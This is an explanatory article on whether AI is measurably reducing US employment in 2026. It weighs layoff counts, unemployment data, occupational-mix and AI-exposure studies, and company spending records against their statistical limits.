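The unemployment rate often moves by 0.1 percentage points in a month, so a rise of that size would not be evidence of AI's effect. A rise of half a point would be noticeable, but to cause it, AI would have to eliminate jobs at seven to thirteen times April's rate, month after month. Even then, economists would have to separate AI's effect from other causes.

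The low unemployment rate is good evidence against mass replacement, but it doesn't cast doubt on the Challenger count. The rate would be about the same whether AI had caused all of the 142,393 cuts attributed to it through November or none of them.

Goldman Sachs has estimated that AI reduces employment by about 16,000 jobs a month. A year of such losses, 192,000 jobs, would raise the unemployment rate by only about 0.1 percentage points even if nobody affected found other work. A monthly loss of 16,000 would also be hard to see in the job figures, because the BLS has since revised its estimate for September 2026 alone by 57,000.

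### Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs

Researchers look for smaller effects by comparing jobs in which AI can do much of the work with jobs in which it can't.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, written by the researchers behind the first edition of that analysis, explains that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs most at risk. Suppose 12 of every 100 workers were clerks when ChatGPT came out and 10 are now. The mix has then shifted by two points, and the researchers can check whether it is shifting faster than it used to.

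Yale researchers found that the job market wasn't shifting fast enough to suggest a major disruption. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, reported that an early 2026 edition of their analysis also found that people who had lost jobs highly exposed to AI were not staying unemployed any longer than before. According to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, the changes since ChatGPT have been somewhat sharper than those after the arrival of computers and the internet, but broadly similar. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) covers the newest analysis, from 14 October, which again found no clear link between AI use and employment.

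This is a test for large changes. If AI eliminated 500,000 office jobs and all those people found work in other occupations, the occupational mix would shift by only 0.3 percentage points. The test also can't detect changes within an occupation, which seem to be common. Traders Union reported that the Yale researchers think AI has changed the content of jobs more than it has eliminated them.

Anthropic took a different approach in a March 2026 study of unemployment. It began with ratings of which tasks a language model could help people do at least twice as fast. It then used records of how people use its model Claude to see which of those tasks AI was doing at work. A task counts in full if people hand it over to Claude completely, and half if Claude only assists. For example, if someone spends 40% of the week on tasks that Claude does alone, 40% on tasks it assists with and 20% on other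 work, the job scores 60%. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, while about 30% of workers, including cooks and mechanics, scored zero.

The researchers compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those who scored zero. Since ChatGPT's release, the exposed group's rate had risen very slightly relative to the other group's, by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

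Anthropic estimated that the study could detect a difference of about one percentage point. A quarter of the labour force is about 43 million people, so AI would have to put around 430,000 of them out of work to produce a detectable difference. If everyone affected by the AI-attributed cuts announced from January to November had come from this group and was still unemployed, the group's unemployment rate would have risen by only a third of a percentage point.

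The study can rule out much larger effects. In the recession of 2007 to 2009, US unemployment doubled from 5% to 10%. If AI doubled unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers, their rate would rise from 3% to 6%, adding about 1.3 million unemployed people. Anthropic expects its method would show this clearly. If everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their jobs, national unemployment would reach 13%, which would be obvious without a study.

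Three features of the study limit what it shows about the layoffs of 2026:

- It came out before most of them. Employers announced over 90% of the year's AI-attributed cuts after February.
- The ratings of what AI can do date from early 2023. A task that no model could speed up then gets a score of zero even if Claude does it now. Only 3% of the recorded use was on such tasks, but that share may grow as models improve.
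- The records cover only Claude, so an occupation that mostly uses other companies' models would look less exposed than it is.

The second and third problems can put exposed workers in the wrong group. Suppose AI raises unemployment by one percentage point in every job it affects, but a quarter of the people in the supposedly unaffected group are in such jobs. That group's rate then rises by 0.25 points, so the researchers measure a difference of 0.75 points instead of 1, and 0.75 is too small for them to detect.

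AI could also affect pay before it affects employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, used the same kind of Claude records to examine 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found no detectable effect on employment, but wages after inflation had grown more slowly in the occupations that used AI more. Counts of layoffs and unemployment don't include people who keep their jobs but miss a pay rise.

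Lightcast, a company that analyses labour market data, has reached a similar conclusion about jobs. In October its economist Elena Magrini responded to claims that AI is replacing workers "en masse" by saying "we are not seeing that in the labor data". Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes her, and its full headline adds that the labour data "isn't buying it". Her statement is compatible with the number in the headline, because even if AI had caused all 112,713 cuts, they would equal about 0.07% of US payroll jobs, which few people would call mass replacement.

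### Companies that spend the most on AI

The executive surveys discussed earlier mostly found that AI has had little effect on employment so far. Spending records are another way to check this, because they don't depend on what executives remember or want to admit.

The financial services firm Ramp compared AI spending with headcount at more than 21,000 US firms. Herrera reported in August that the heaviest spenders increased their staff by 10% over two years and their entry-level hiring by 12%. The bottom two-thirds of AI adopters did not grow their headcount. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, said there was no broad job loss among them either.

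This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies buy AI mainly to cut staff. But the heaviest spenders tended to be small companies that may have been growing anyway. Kharazian acknowledged that many were already growing, though he said they grew even faster after adopting AI.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study of young workers, raised a different objection. Companies that adopt AI may grow by taking customers from those that don't, so total employment could fall even while every adopter is hiring.

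Suppose a town has two bookkeeping firms, each with 100 employees and 1,000 clients. One adopts AI, which saves a fifth of the labour per client. That firm cuts its prices and wins 400 clients from the other. It now has 1,400 clients and needs 112 people, while its competitor has 600 clients and needs 60. A study of AI adopters would find that headcount had grown by 12%, but the town has lost 28 of its 200 bookkeeping jobs. The second firm would probably blame its layoffs on lost business, so Challenger wouldn't count them under AI.

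Ramp's result therefore says more about what happens to people at a company that adopts AI than about what happens to their occupation.

### The labour market in late 2026

Employment data showed little sign of trouble through the summer. CBS News' *Job cuts plunge to a 2-year low despite AI fears, economic shocks* (2026) reported in August that both announced job cuts and new claims for unemployment benefits were falling. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) put the October layoff rate at 1%, close to a historic low.

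Irwin also noted that job openings rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two fields where many people expect AI to do the most damage. This counts against a general collapse in demand for office workers, but one month of openings is weak evidence. For April, the BLS first reported a jump of 668,000 in professional and business services, then cut its April figure by 242,000 a month later. Employers can also advertise jobs without filling them, and the hiring rate didn't change in October.

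The November jobs report, published on 4 December, showed that employers had cut 6,000 jobs, while economists had expected them to add about 90,000. The BLS also lowered its estimates for September and October by a total of 78,000, leaving a gain of 3,000 for September (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*).

November's job losses have little to do with the 20,992 AI-attributed cuts that Challenger counted for the same month. Many of the cuts announced in November are due over several years, and the industries that lost the most jobs were not the ones most exposed to AI. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports losses of 31,000 in leisure and hospitality, 13,000 in transportation and warehousing, and 12,000 in government. Financial activities also lost jobs. Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs, which Rainey attributes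 partly to investment in AI.

Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0%, the lowest since January 2025, because 178,000 people left the labour force. Associated Press' *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (2026) explains that tighter immigration policy and baby boomers' retirement have reduced the number of people looking for work. Some economists think the country may now need almost no new jobs each month to keep unemployment steady.

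This makes both figures harder to use as evidence about AI. Job growth may be weak because employers can't find people to hire, even if they still need them. A low unemployment rate no longer shows that everyone who wants a job can find one, because the labour force shrank by a million over the year. If all those people had stayed in it and looked for work without success, the rate would be about half a percentage point higher.

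Economists disagreed about what the report meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", because most people who want a job already have one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a "low hire, low fire" economy. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas told The New York Times that the economy was adjusting to slow job growth, with rising productivity making up more of the difference. This pattern would also appear if AI were letting companies produce more with the same staff, but productivity can rise for many other reasons.

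### Effects that national figures can miss

AI may be reducing employment mainly by slowing hiring, as *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggested in November. About three million people quit their jobs in April, according to JOLTS. If employers had left 1% of those jobs unfilled because of AI, they would have eliminated about 30,000 jobs that month without laying anyone off, more than the 21,490 cuts they attributed to AI.

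The people who miss out on those jobs may not count as unemployed. The BLS counts only people who are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. In August, another 5.7 million people said they wanted a job but did not meet that definition. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer might also return to university or take a job in a shop.

National averages can hide effects on small groups too. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, found that initial employment had fallen by five percentage points among graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI. Both findings can be right because those graduates are only some of each year's total.

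Statewide figures can also hide local changes. In June, the California Policy Lab found no statewide jump in unemployment claims from exposed occupations since the release of ChatGPT, but Herrera reported that it found a significant increase around San Francisco. A programmer there might reasonably worry about AI even though California's overall figures look normal.

Comparisons between occupations can also miss an effect of AI that spreads from one occupation to another. If laid-off office workers take jobs as waiters and drivers, they may push other people out of those jobs. Unemployment then rises both in the occupations exposed to AI and in those that aren't, and the difference between the two groups hardly changes. Anthropic acknowledges that it would not attribute such a parallel rise to AI.

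Finally, the effect may come later. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab told Rogelberg in February that the next big test would be a recession, because companies would then have a stronger reason to adopt AI on a large scale. She pointed to the Napoleonic Wars, when trade restrictions led British mill owners to invest quickly in machines that replaced weavers.
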